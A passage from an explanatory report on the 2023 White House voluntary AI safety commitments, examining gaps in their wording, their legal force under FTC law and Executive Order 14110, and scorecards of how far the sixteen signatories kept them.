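The clause does not specify whether "regulations" means only federal rules or also includes state and foreign laws. It also does not name anyone to decide when a new rule covers substantially the same issues. A company could argue that a law requiring public reports had ended its promise on reporting, or even all of its commitments. Because the clause records only what companies "intend", a signatory that changed its mind would not be breaking a fixed term.

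If no such regulation arrives, the commitments continue indefinitely. They do not depend on a particular president remaining in office, and Wang and colleagues noted that they survived the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI. But the text includes no schedule for review, so commitments written for the models of mid-2023 could remain in effect long after those models are obsolete.

### What the companies were already doing

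*Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* (Diamond, 2023) reports that White House officials conceded that some companies had already put some of the commitments into effect. A promise that only confirms existing practice has low additionality, meaning that it changes little about what the company would have done anyway. It can still be worth having, because it may discourage the company from dropping the practice later.

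Microsoft's account is the most detailed, and much of the joint text described work the company was already doing. In a 13-page list of pledges dated two days before the announcement, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it would "continue to test its AI systems" by red-teaming. It already had a bug bounty programme. It had helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which maintains a technical standard for recording where media files come from, and in May it had announced that it would use the standard to label images from two of its products. It had also published notes on the capabilities and limitations of 15 AI services, including the one through which it sold OpenAI's models.

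Some of Microsoft's pledges were new. It promised to publish an annual transparency report and to have independent experts red-team any highly capable model it might train in future. For the OpenAI models it was already selling, it would refer customers to OpenAI's published red-teaming results. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* is less detailed, but the company likewise wrote that it would "continue" to refine its governance practices and to invest in research on dangerous capabilities.

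Outside observers disagreed about how new the external testing was. NYU's Stern business school argued in an analysis that all the companies surely tested their products already and that the use of outside testers was new. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, stated that many established companies already employed independent testers. Diamond reported that this was the first time all seven had committed to outside testing before release. These accounts are compatible if only some of the seven were already using outside experts, in which case the commitment changed most for the companies that were not.

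Commercial interest would have led companies to take some of the other steps anyway. Fist noted that training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars, which gave its owner a strong reason to protect the weights. Companies also have a reason to advertise what their models can do, but less reason to publish weaknesses. The law firm Slaughter and May observed in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that several companies already released some information about their models while withholding the rest on grounds of competition and safety. The firm questioned whether the commitments would make them release more than they wanted to.

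The Frontier Model Forum is a plausible example of a real change, but its cause is hard to determine. Microsoft's list, written before the July announcement, already included a joint promise by the forum's four founders to work with the White House to "identify or establish" such a body. The idea may have come from the negotiations or from the companies before the negotiations began.

The available evidence suggests that the commitments added little to what the leading laboratories would have done anyway on internal testing, the security of model weights and reports of capabilities. They probably added more on outside testing and the disclosure of unfavourable results, especially at companies with less developed safety programmes. A firmer estimate would require a record of what each company was doing before it signed, which the commitments did not include.

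### What the text left out

The commitments contain no penalties. Officials acknowledged to Diamond that the White House had no mechanism for enforcing them, although a company that broke a public promise might still face a case under consumer-protection law. The White House also did not arrange any monitoring, and the text names no auditor and does not require companies to report on their progress. The 2026 accord mentions independent evaluators and oversight by company boards but does not require companies to adopt either, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

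Microsoft set deadlines for itself, so deadlines were feasible for at least some of the promises. It expected to finish the engineering for its image labels by the end of 2023. The same document described a promise by the forum's four founders to update the White House on safety standards at the end of that year. The joint text gives no such dates for image labels or safety standards. Diamond reported officials as saying that companies would begin carrying out the commitments "immediately", but the companies could still take years to finish.

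The full text also has no rules for releasing model weights. It commits companies to protecting unreleased weights but leaves them free to publish those weights at any time. The fact sheet comes slightly closer to a rule, stating that companies should release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre, the executive vice president of CNAS, called this line "a gaping hole". Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 days before the announcement, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day. Once the weights are public, anyone with the necessary skill can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

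This omission probably reflected a disagreement among the signatories. Meta published the weights of some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant to do so, sometimes citing the risk of misuse. Ee and O'Brien also described the argument that openness supports accountability and lets many more people look for safety problems. They were not surprised that the companies had reached no consensus. Meta might not have signed if the commitments had included a strict rule.

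The text also does not connect the results of testing to the decision to release a model. Ee and O'Brien noted that it does not require anyone to brief senior managers on the results before they decide, or to give outside experts access to the final version rather than an earlier one. A company could discover a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway without breaking the first commitment. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* had gone further nine months earlier by recommending that developers be prepared not to deploy an unsafe system. Microsoft also went further in its proposals for a licensing law, under which developers would notify the government before large training runs, test models at several checkpoints and accept limits on deployment that depended on the level of risk.

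The promises on testing and reporting apply only to public releases. A company that used a powerful model only internally would have to protect the weights, if the model was in scope, but would not have to red-team the model or publish anything about it.

The watermarking commitment leaves out text. The White House fact sheets refer to AI-generated "content", while the full commitment covers only sound and images. Withers called this a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems of the time mainly produced text. He acknowledged that people can usually defeat watermarks, for example by paraphrasing a marked passage. Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether technical or political obstacles explained the omission, but they warned that it left written disinformation unaddressed.

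### The case for short and general wording

Supporters of the commitments could reply that a more exact text would have taken longer and attracted fewer signatures. The White House itself chose voluntary commitments for speed, although Reed told Diamond that officials had also pressed the companies to make them as robust as possible. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) that quick action had created a foundation for later work. A year later, several people told Transformer that voluntary terms had also let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in action.

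General wording also let one list cover a chip designer, a maker of photo-editing software and a developer of chatbots. A detailed rule on red-teaming language models would have meant little to some of them. Wang and colleagues accepted that flexibility had value but doubted that a single list was the best way to achieve it. Some commitments, such as extra protection for model weights, made little sense for signatories that largely did not develop models. Wang and colleagues pointed to a better design in the voluntary commitments on image-based sexual abuse that the White House obtained in 2024. Meta and Microsoft accepted different obligations in that agreement, suited to their platforms.

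The argument that the companies were too diverse to accept more specific promises is stronger for September than for July. The first seven companies included most of those able to build a frontier model, as Fist pointed out, and they had enough in common to accept more specific promises about testing. Speed better explains the July text, since experts had not settled how to test for dangerous capabilities and the companies disagreed about releasing model weights. But neither speed nor diversity explains the lack of a reporting requirement. Wang and colleagues suggested that signatories to such agreements could publish a report after six months listing what they had done on each commitment. This requirement would have taken one sentence to write and could have applied equally to Nvidia, Adobe and OpenAI.

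## What legal force the promises had

The 2023 commitments carried no penalty of their own, but the government had other legal tools, each of which covered only some of the promises. The FTC could act against deception, President Biden could use existing statutes to require some of what the companies had promised, and federal agencies could put similar terms into testing agreements and purchase contracts.

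### How deception law applies to a promise

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices. Only the FTC can enforce it, so a customer who feels misled cannot sue under it. In a policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out what it must find:

- A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers. The FTC does not have to show that it actually misled anyone.
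- The consumer was acting reasonably. The FTC considers the overall impression, and if a claim has several reasonable meanings, the seller is liable for a false one.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it also treats claims as material if they significantly involve safety.

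The FTC generally does not pursue obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously.

Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a law firm's response to the July 2023 announcement, argues for using this power. Senior representatives had publicly affirmed the promises at the White House, and several companies had repeated them on their websites. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. Joining those programmes was voluntary, but a false claim of compliance was still deceptive. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reports that the FTC has also warned AI companies to honour commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made".

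The precedents are helpful but not exact. Companies in Privacy Shield had to certify their compliance to the Commerce Department every year, which gave the FTC a dated statement to check, but signatories to the 2023 commitments never had to certify anything.

### A precise promise and a vague one

The promise to publish a report on each significant new model is one of the easiest to enforce. Suppose a signatory describes this promise on its website, releases its most powerful model yet and never publishes a report. The promise was express, anyone can see that the report is missing, and a reasonable reader would have expected one for such a model. The company might reply that the model fell outside the scope clause, but the FTC says that fine print may not correct a misleading headline.

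Materiality is more open to dispute. The FTC could rely on its presumption that express claims are material and on the report's connection with safety. The company could answer that hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because of a technical report. The FTC might do better to point to business customers, who may need the report to decide whether a model suits their own products, since the agency judges a claim aimed at a particular group by its effect on a reasonable member of that group.

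The case would be much weaker if the company published a report with little detail or published it months late. As WilmerHale pointed out, the commitment does not specify how often companies must report or in how much detail. The company might also argue that it had meant to keep the promise and later changed its mind. That defence would be harder to make if the company had continued to advertise the promise after it stopped keeping it.

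The promise to empower trust and safety teams is far harder to enforce. If a company halved its safety team but gave the remaining staff the right to delay a release, the team would have fewer people and more authority, and the text gives no way to decide whether that counts as empowering it. The FTC would struggle to identify a false statement. It would also struggle to show that consumers would have chosen differently, since they could not have known what the company was promising.

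The FTC might still win an extreme case. If a company abolished its safety team but left the pledge on its website, the FTC could argue that any reasonable reader would take the pledge to mean that the company had such a team. Kelley Drye stressed that the FTC considers how a claim strikes an ordinary consumer rather than "a contracts lawyer", so loose wording is not a complete defence.

Some promises, such as the one to restrict access to model weights, are fairly specific, but outsiders cannot see whether a company is keeping them. The FTC, unlike outside researchers, can compel a company to hand over documents. But it needs a reason to investigate, and an outsider is unlikely to notice poor security until someone steals the weights.

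Even a successful deception case might not make a company do what it had promised. The FTC's final order against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, requires the company to stop making false or unsupported claims. A similar order against a signatory would bar it from misdescribing its safety testing, but would not necessarily require it to test. A company could also withdraw a promise openly. It would then face little risk under deception law for later models, because consumers would no longer have a reason to rely on the promise.

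### The FTC's record

By late 2026 the FTC had brought no known case over the 2023 commitments, although Kelley Drye had predicted that it "probably will" find ways to enforce them. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI, opened in the month of the first signing, covered some of the same subjects. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the agency asked how OpenAI assessed risk before releasing a model. It also asked about complaints of harms that OpenAI had listed as "safety challenges" in its published report on GPT-4. Regulators can therefore draw questions from a frank safety report, which gives companies a reason to be less frank.

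The FTC's completed AI cases mostly concern what smaller companies told their customers. The agency began its Operation AI Comply campaign with five simultaneous actions, some against businesses that used the "AI" label to sell what the law firm Benesch called "classic get-rich" schemes. The campaign continued after the administration changed in January 2025, but the agency's approach narrowed. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review earlier investigations and orders that might "unduly burden AI innovation".

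In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The agency concluded that it could not treat a tool as unlawful merely because someone might misuse it, but it continued to pursue false claims about products. A proposed order against Air AI includes an $18 million judgment over alleged deception about earnings, refunds and the performance of its products. A case over a specific false statement about safety testing would fit this approach better than one alleging that a company had released a model that was too dangerous.

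In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on how deception law applies to companies that market AI systems. According to DiResta, the proposal addressed companies that distort their systems' answers to serve undisclosed aims, not promises to test for dangerous capabilities. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, agreed in a comment that AI products are not exempt from Section 5, citing earlier cases against companies such as DoNotPay and Evolv Technologies over claims about how well their products worked.

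One day after technology leaders signed the 2026 accord, Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency had begun the investigation that summer, and a spokesperson later confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each subpoena, sent on 14 October, ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The agency also planned to make senior executives testify.

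These subjects overlap with the 2023 commitments, but no public account of the investigation connects it to them. The demands let the FTC gather evidence before any lawsuit, and it may never bring one.

States have consumer-protection laws much like Section 5. At least eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults, according to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). The Florida Attorney General had already filed a separate suit, accusing the company of "falsely assuring users it was safe" and seeking damages. If courts accept such claims, companies will have more reason to be careful about the safety promises they make to the public.

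Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices, even if they involve no false statement. In its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), the civil-liberties group EPIC asked the FTC to act against OpenAI partly on this ground. EPIC argued that the company had failed to meet "established public policies", which the FTC may consider as evidence of unfairness but not as the main basis for finding it. The policies EPIC listed were an international set of AI principles, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, the NIST risk framework and Biden's executive order on AI, but not the 2023 commitments.

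### What Biden's executive order made compulsory

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, relying on the Defense Production Act for the legal authority to impose duties on companies. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, describes the act as a Cold War-era law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) contains the order's full text.

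Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Until the secretary set a different threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

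Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second and sufficiently fast internal connections. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the general threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and the biological threshold in about 17 minutes. Real training runs take longer because clusters do not reach that maximum.

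A company could check by arithmetic whether a model met these thresholds, which it could not do with the commitments' scope clause. A computing threshold can miss a dangerous model built with fewer operations. The secretary could revise the thresholds without going to Congress.

The order overlapped with three of the eight commitments.

| Commitment | What the order required above the threshold | What stayed voluntary |
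|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Reports to the government on test results and related safety measures | Use of outside testers; at first, whether to test at all |
| Information sharing | Reports to the government on training plans, security and test results | Sharing with other companies |
| Model-weight security | Reports on who held the weights and how the company protected them | The level of protection |
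| The other five commitments | No equivalent duty | All of the promised action |

The duties were almost entirely duties to report. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, a company had to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on certain risks, so one that had done no such testing would have had no results to report. The risks included biological weapons, attacks on software and self-replication, but not bias or discrimination, which the companies had promised to test for. A company that reported poor security for its model weights would still have met its duty, and the reporting provisions gave the government no power to stop a release.

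The reports also went to the government, not the public, so the promise to publish each model's capabilities and limitations remained voluntary. Biden committed to helping develop labels for AI-generated content but did not require the signatories to use them.

The order went further for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. It directed officials to build NIST's voluntary risk framework into security guidelines and then take steps to make suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory. These binding requirements would apply to infrastructure operators, not to AI developers as such.

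Biden had less control over the FTC, an independent agency, and could not use the order to make it enforce the commitments. The order excluded independent agencies from its definition of "agency" and only encouraged the FTC to consider using its powers "as it deems appropriate".

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It had lasted less than fifteen months, and the companies' duties under it ended without a vote in Congress. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could attempt a similar order.

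### Testing agreements and federal purchasing

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that the government has since renamed. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that the agreements would enable "formal collaboration" on research, testing and evaluation. ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024) reported that the agreements set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to evaluate and reduce risks.

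These agreements were more specific than the first of the 2023 commitments, in which the companies promised to use independent experts without naming any. Two of the companies had now agreed on a government tester. But each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding. The institute could not use it to force a company to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a flaw. A company could stop cooperating, and a new administration could change the institute's priorities. The other fourteen signatories were not parties to either agreement.

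The agreements may have had more practical influence than their legal status implies. A company that gives the government early access risks an awkward dispute if it ignores a serious finding. It would also have to be careful about advertising that the government had tested a model, since a false claim could be deceptive under Section 5.

Federal purchasing could create firmer obligations. An agency can require a supplier to provide test results, protect data or report incidents as a condition of a contract. If the supplier accepts and then fails to comply, the agency can use the remedies in the contract, which may include ending it. This gives the government some influence over signatories that sell to it, such as Microsoft and Palantir. But a contract normally covers only the product the agency buys, and a company that does not want the business can refuse the terms.

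When the first companies signed the commitments in July 2023, the law firm WilmerHale expected the White House Office of Management and Budget to release draft guidance that summer on how agencies should buy and use AI. Such guidance binds a supplier only when an agency writes the terms into a contract, and a later administration can replace the guidance without a new law. The office issued guidance on buying AI in 2024 and replaced it in April 2025.

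None of this made the 2023 commitments themselves conditions of sale. An agency could have asked a supplier to comply with them, but their vague wording would have caused the same problem in a contract dispute as in a deception case. An agency that wanted a particular test done before it bought a model would have done better to specify that test.

### Whether the promises had any force

WilmerHale wrote in July 2023 that the commitments "lack any enforcement mechanism", and their text does not contain one. Kelley Drye disagreed, writing, "Actually, the FTC can enforce these pledges." Kelley Drye was right that consumer-protection law still applies to promises that a company calls voluntary, but it did not regard FTC enforcement as a substitute for legislation.

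The promises therefore had some legal force. A signatory that published false statements about its safety tests would have run a real legal risk. For less than fifteen months, developers of the largest models also had to report to the government on subjects that several of the promises covered. But that duty came from the order and the Defense Production Act, and would have applied to a company that had never signed.

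In practice the promises had little force. More than three years passed without a known FTC case over them. The threat of a case may still have influenced companies, since a company can keep a specific promise on its lawyers' advice without outsiders knowing. That risk also gives companies a reason to avoid specific promises. A signatory that commits "generally" to empowering its safety team takes on less risk than one that promises to employ 50 safety researchers and publish their findings.

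A statute can make a company's own safety promises easier to enforce. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by not following its own published safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the law, the group did not have to argue that OpenAI had misled consumers. OpenAI denied the allegation. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", so even with a statute behind the promise, the dispute depended on what the company had promised.

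## How far the companies kept their promises

The White House arranged no monitoring of the 2023 commitments, so academics and journalists tried to check them from outside. Public documents gave them good evidence of what a company had disclosed about keeping its promises, but patchy evidence of whether it had kept them and poor evidence of whether the promises were the reason it acted.

### Scoring all sixteen signatories

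In the most thorough check, Wang and colleagues applied their 30 yes-or-no tests to all 16 signatories. They counted only what each company had itself published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly so that every company would control its own score. For each company, they gathered technical reports, blog posts, policies and model cards (short documents describing a model's uses and limits). They then ran an automated search for anything they had missed and read the results by hand. For tests about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

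The two scorers disagreed on 117 of the 480 results, and the whole team settled those disagreements by discussion. That is an average of about seven disputed scores per company, so a gap of one or two points between companies means little.

The researchers scored the red-teaming commitment using three tests. For in-house testing, a company had to distinguish it from outside testing and show that it covered at least misuse, societal risks and national security. For outside testing, the company had to describe an organised exercise with independent experts, and a bug bounty did not count. For the third test, its red-teaming had to cover all the risks listed in the commitment, from weapons to self-replication.

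| Company | In-house testing | Outside testing | All listed risks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes: described in its report on o1 | Yes: a network of outside experts | Yes | 100% |
| Google | Yes: a company-wide red team | Yes: independent groups and a public contest | No: nothing on tool use | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes: a dedicated AI red team | No: unclear whether outsiders had tested its models | No: nothing on self-replication | 33% |
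| Cohere | No evidence | Yes: the same public contest | No evidence | 33% |
| Salesforce | No: 19 exercises, but no evidence that they covered the required risks | No: two exercises, with too little detail | No evidence | 0% |

Salesforce reported 21 testing exercises but scored zero because it published so little about them. Cohere earned a third of the marks for taking part in one contest, the public evaluation at the DEF CON hackers' convention. The scores measure what companies documented, so Salesforce may well have tested its models more than Cohere did.

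### Large differences between companies

The average score across all 30 tests was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 tests, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7%. None of the other ten companies scored higher than IBM's 53.3%.

Apple came last with 13.3%, or four tests. It had signed only five months before the cut-off date, while the others had signed more than 15 months before it. Apple had said it intended to label AI-generated images in their metadata, but the researchers found no evidence that it had started.

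The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspected that the commitments suited the first group's businesses better. They found a wider gap between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, who averaged 74.4%, and the other ten signatories, who averaged 40.7%.

These two gaps are largely the same, because by the end of 2024 the forum's members were all the July signatories except Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the September average, so signing early does not seem to have mattered much in itself. The high scorers were the large or well-funded developers of frontier models, for whom most of the promises were written. Forum membership also earned each of them two points out of 30, since the researchers accepted it as evidence of sharing information, but this explains only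 about 7 of the 34 percentage points between members and non-members.

### Misleading averages

The averages for the eight commitments range from 92% to 17%, and several of them need some unpacking.

| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | Eight companies got full marks by default |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described capabilities; five published evaluations of severe risks |
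| Research on societal risks | 55% | Twelve had advanced safety research; two showed that they had empowered a safety team |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 had joined a suitable forum; two gave the government non-public information |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Two covered all the listed risks |
| Help with major social problems | 35% | None passed the test on helping citizens understand AI |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 34% | Eight had no programme that qualified |
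| Model-weight security | 17% or 22.9% | Eleven published nothing that counted, if Palantir is among them |

The watermarking average overstates how well the companies kept this commitment. The flagship models of eight signatories, including Anthropic, IBM and Nvidia, produced neither sound nor images, so the commitment did not apply to them. The researchers gave those companies all four points anyway, which added 13 percentage points to each one's overall score. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was about 84%, still the highest for any commitment, and only Apple scored zero. Inflection's 11 passes out of 30 include the four default points, so it passed only seven of the 26 tests that applied to it. If the default points and their corresponding tests are excluded for every company, the overall average falls to just under 50%.

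Wang and colleagues give two averages for the security of model weights, 17% and 22.9%, because they score Palantir in two ways. In their discussion they list it among eleven companies that scored zero, but in their detailed scores they give it full marks by default because, to their knowledge, it did not develop frontier models. With eleven companies at zero, three at 66.7% (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) and two at 33.3% (Amazon and Google), the average is (3 × 66.7 + 2 × 33.3) ÷ 16, or 16.7%. Raising Palantir to 100% brings it to 22.9%. Palantir's full marks probably also account for most of the difference between the overall average of 53% in one version of the study and the 52% in the abstract published in October 2025.

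A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that a company broke its promise. The signatories promised to protect their model weights but not to publish how, and only the public reporting commitment required publication. IBM and Nvidia sell security services of this kind to customers, but they scored zero because they did not clearly disclose that they used the same protections for their own models. Meta scored zero on insider threats because it said it intended to detect them but did not show that it had done so.

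Companies have a fair reason for saying little about how they secure their model weights, since describing their defences in detail could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accepted this, but pointed out that for each of the three tests on weight security, at least one company had passed. The others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

The average score for reports of flaws is low partly because of the scoring method. The researchers scored creating a new bounty and extending an old one separately, so a company that did only one, as the text of the commitment allows, got 50%. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta all got 50% for this reason. If either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept the promise and the other eight did not show that they had.

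A score of zero comes closest to showing a breach on the public reporting commitment, because the companies had promised to publish. Every company described what its models could do, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published evaluations of severe risks such as help with weapons. Five companies published the results of adversarial tests, while Amazon, Google and Meta described their tests without giving the results. Companies disclosed most readily the information that helped sell their products, as one would expect when there is no penalty for breaking a promise.

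A pass does not prove good conduct either, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta earned its point for protecting children through partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Google earned two points for stating the suitable and unsuitable uses of its flagship Gemini model, based on documents about Gemma, a separate family of models. The researchers were strict on other tests. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but neither received the point for public understanding because the fund's stated purpose did not include AI's limitations and impact.

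### What journalists found in 2024

Two publications had checked on the companies in the summer of 2024, a year after the first signing. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of investment in safety research and of progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking. She found less on information sharing, public reporting and outside reports of flaws. Her article and the later study broadly agree, though she relied on short replies from the companies and the researchers used published documents.

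Transformer was more critical. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told the publication that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. The bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk listed in the commitments. Meta replied that it did not test for this specifically, but did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which could be a precursor. The later study supports the criticism, since neither Microsoft nor Meta passed its test for covering all the listed risks.

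The two checks conflict over OpenAI's bounty programme. According to Transformer, the programme excluded problems with the company's models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for bounties, stating that the company had expanded the programme to include such problems. Both accounts could be right if the expansion came late in 2024, but the document Wang and colleagues cite dates from 2023. OpenAI's full marks on this commitment are therefore doubtful.

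Transformer also used testimony from insiders, which the academic study excluded. It cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, in one week. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower said. A company can publish a respectable account of red-teaming that it did too quickly to act on the results. Grant Fergusson of the civil-liberties group EPIC added that even when a company reported comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders often could not learn what it had tested for or what it had found.

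The companies judged their own progress more favourably. In November 2024 they said they were working to fulfil the commitments and giving information to the government and the public (Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*). Eight of them had published some account of their progress, but Wang and colleagues disagreed with parts of these accounts. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models. The researchers counted this as public reporting, because the information-sharing commitment was meant for information a company would not publish. Salesforce cited its bounty programme without specifying that the programme covered its AI systems.

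Anthropic reported on its voluntary commitments in the most useful format, a web page listing each one beside the actions the company had taken. A reader could dispute a specific entry, which is hard to do with a general assurance that a company takes safety seriously.

### Late and missing safety reports in 2025

Outsiders can spot a missing report more easily than a missing test. In the spring of 2025, two of the highest-scoring companies released models without accompanying reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March but did not publish a model card until the middle of April. Google described the first release as experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, the safety report that normally accompanies its major models. OpenAI's explanation was that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

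Both companies could argue that they had complied with the 2023 text. The commitment on public reporting has no deadline, so a late report may still satisfy it. The scope clause also exempts models that do not advance the frontier, which could include GPT-4.1. Google had a weaker case for this exemption because it was promoting Gemini 2.5 Pro as its best model. Customers used that model for about three weeks before they could read a report on its safety. The companies may not have breached the commitment, but they defeated much of its purpose, which was to tell people about a model's limits when they were deciding whether to use it.

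### Transparency and safety since 2024

Nobody has repeated the scoring of all 16 signatories. Two other scorecards cover some of the same companies and practices, and both record declines.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness about data, computing power, models and their effects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14. Among the six companies that the index has covered every year, these two fell from first and second place in 2023 to the bottom two places in 2025.

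Part of that fall comes from changes in the index itself. The researchers made some of the tests harder and added new ones, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from the university centre that runs the project. They also scored four companies for the first time, all of them below average. Without those four, the 2025 average is about 49. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic was among those that prepared a report in 2024 but not in 2025.

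Most of what the index measures, including training data and energy use, was not part of the 2023 commitments, so a lower score is not evidence of a broken promise. The results on evaluations are more relevant. Wan and colleagues found that companies generally published evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail about methods for others to reproduce them. Amazon, Google and OpenAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

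The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is closer to the subject of the commitments. The institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies, including Sneha Revanur of Encode, who had attended Vice President Harris's meeting in July 2023. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, so the grades are informed opinions rather than a count of promises kept. The table lists these grades alongside the results of the two academic scorecards for every signatory that appears in at least two of the three sources.

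| Signatory | Tests passed on the 2023 commitments, end of 2024 | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 | Safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | −14 | C |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | −5 | C+ |
| Google | 76.7% | −6 | C (as Google DeepMind) |
| Amazon | 66.7% | −2 | Not graded |
| Meta | 66.7% | −29 | D+ |
| IBM | 53.3% | Rose, to 95 | Not graded |

IBM's scores show why disclosure should not be treated as a measure of safety. IBM was the most transparent company in the 2025 index, but a year earlier it had scored zero on red-teaming because it had not published enough about how it tested its models or which risks the tests covered.

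Some of the promised practices seem to have improved. The Future of Life Institute credited OpenAI with strong external testing and a comparatively broad risk assessment. It praised Google DeepMind's watermarking and noted that Meta's bounties now covered factors in catastrophic risk, two years after Stein-Perlman had criticised them as narrow. The institute's index has no separate indicator for the security of model weights, so the commitment that scored worst in 2024 also has the least later evidence.

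The clearest retreat was from pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these pledges, and some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The expert reviewers used the phrase "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

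Those pledges came from the companies' own later safety policies, so a company could drop one without breaking the 2023 commitments. The retreat is still relevant to how far anyone can rely on such promises, because the companies rewrote the pledges as their models approached the thresholds, which is when the pledges would have started to restrict them.

### Whether the promises changed anything

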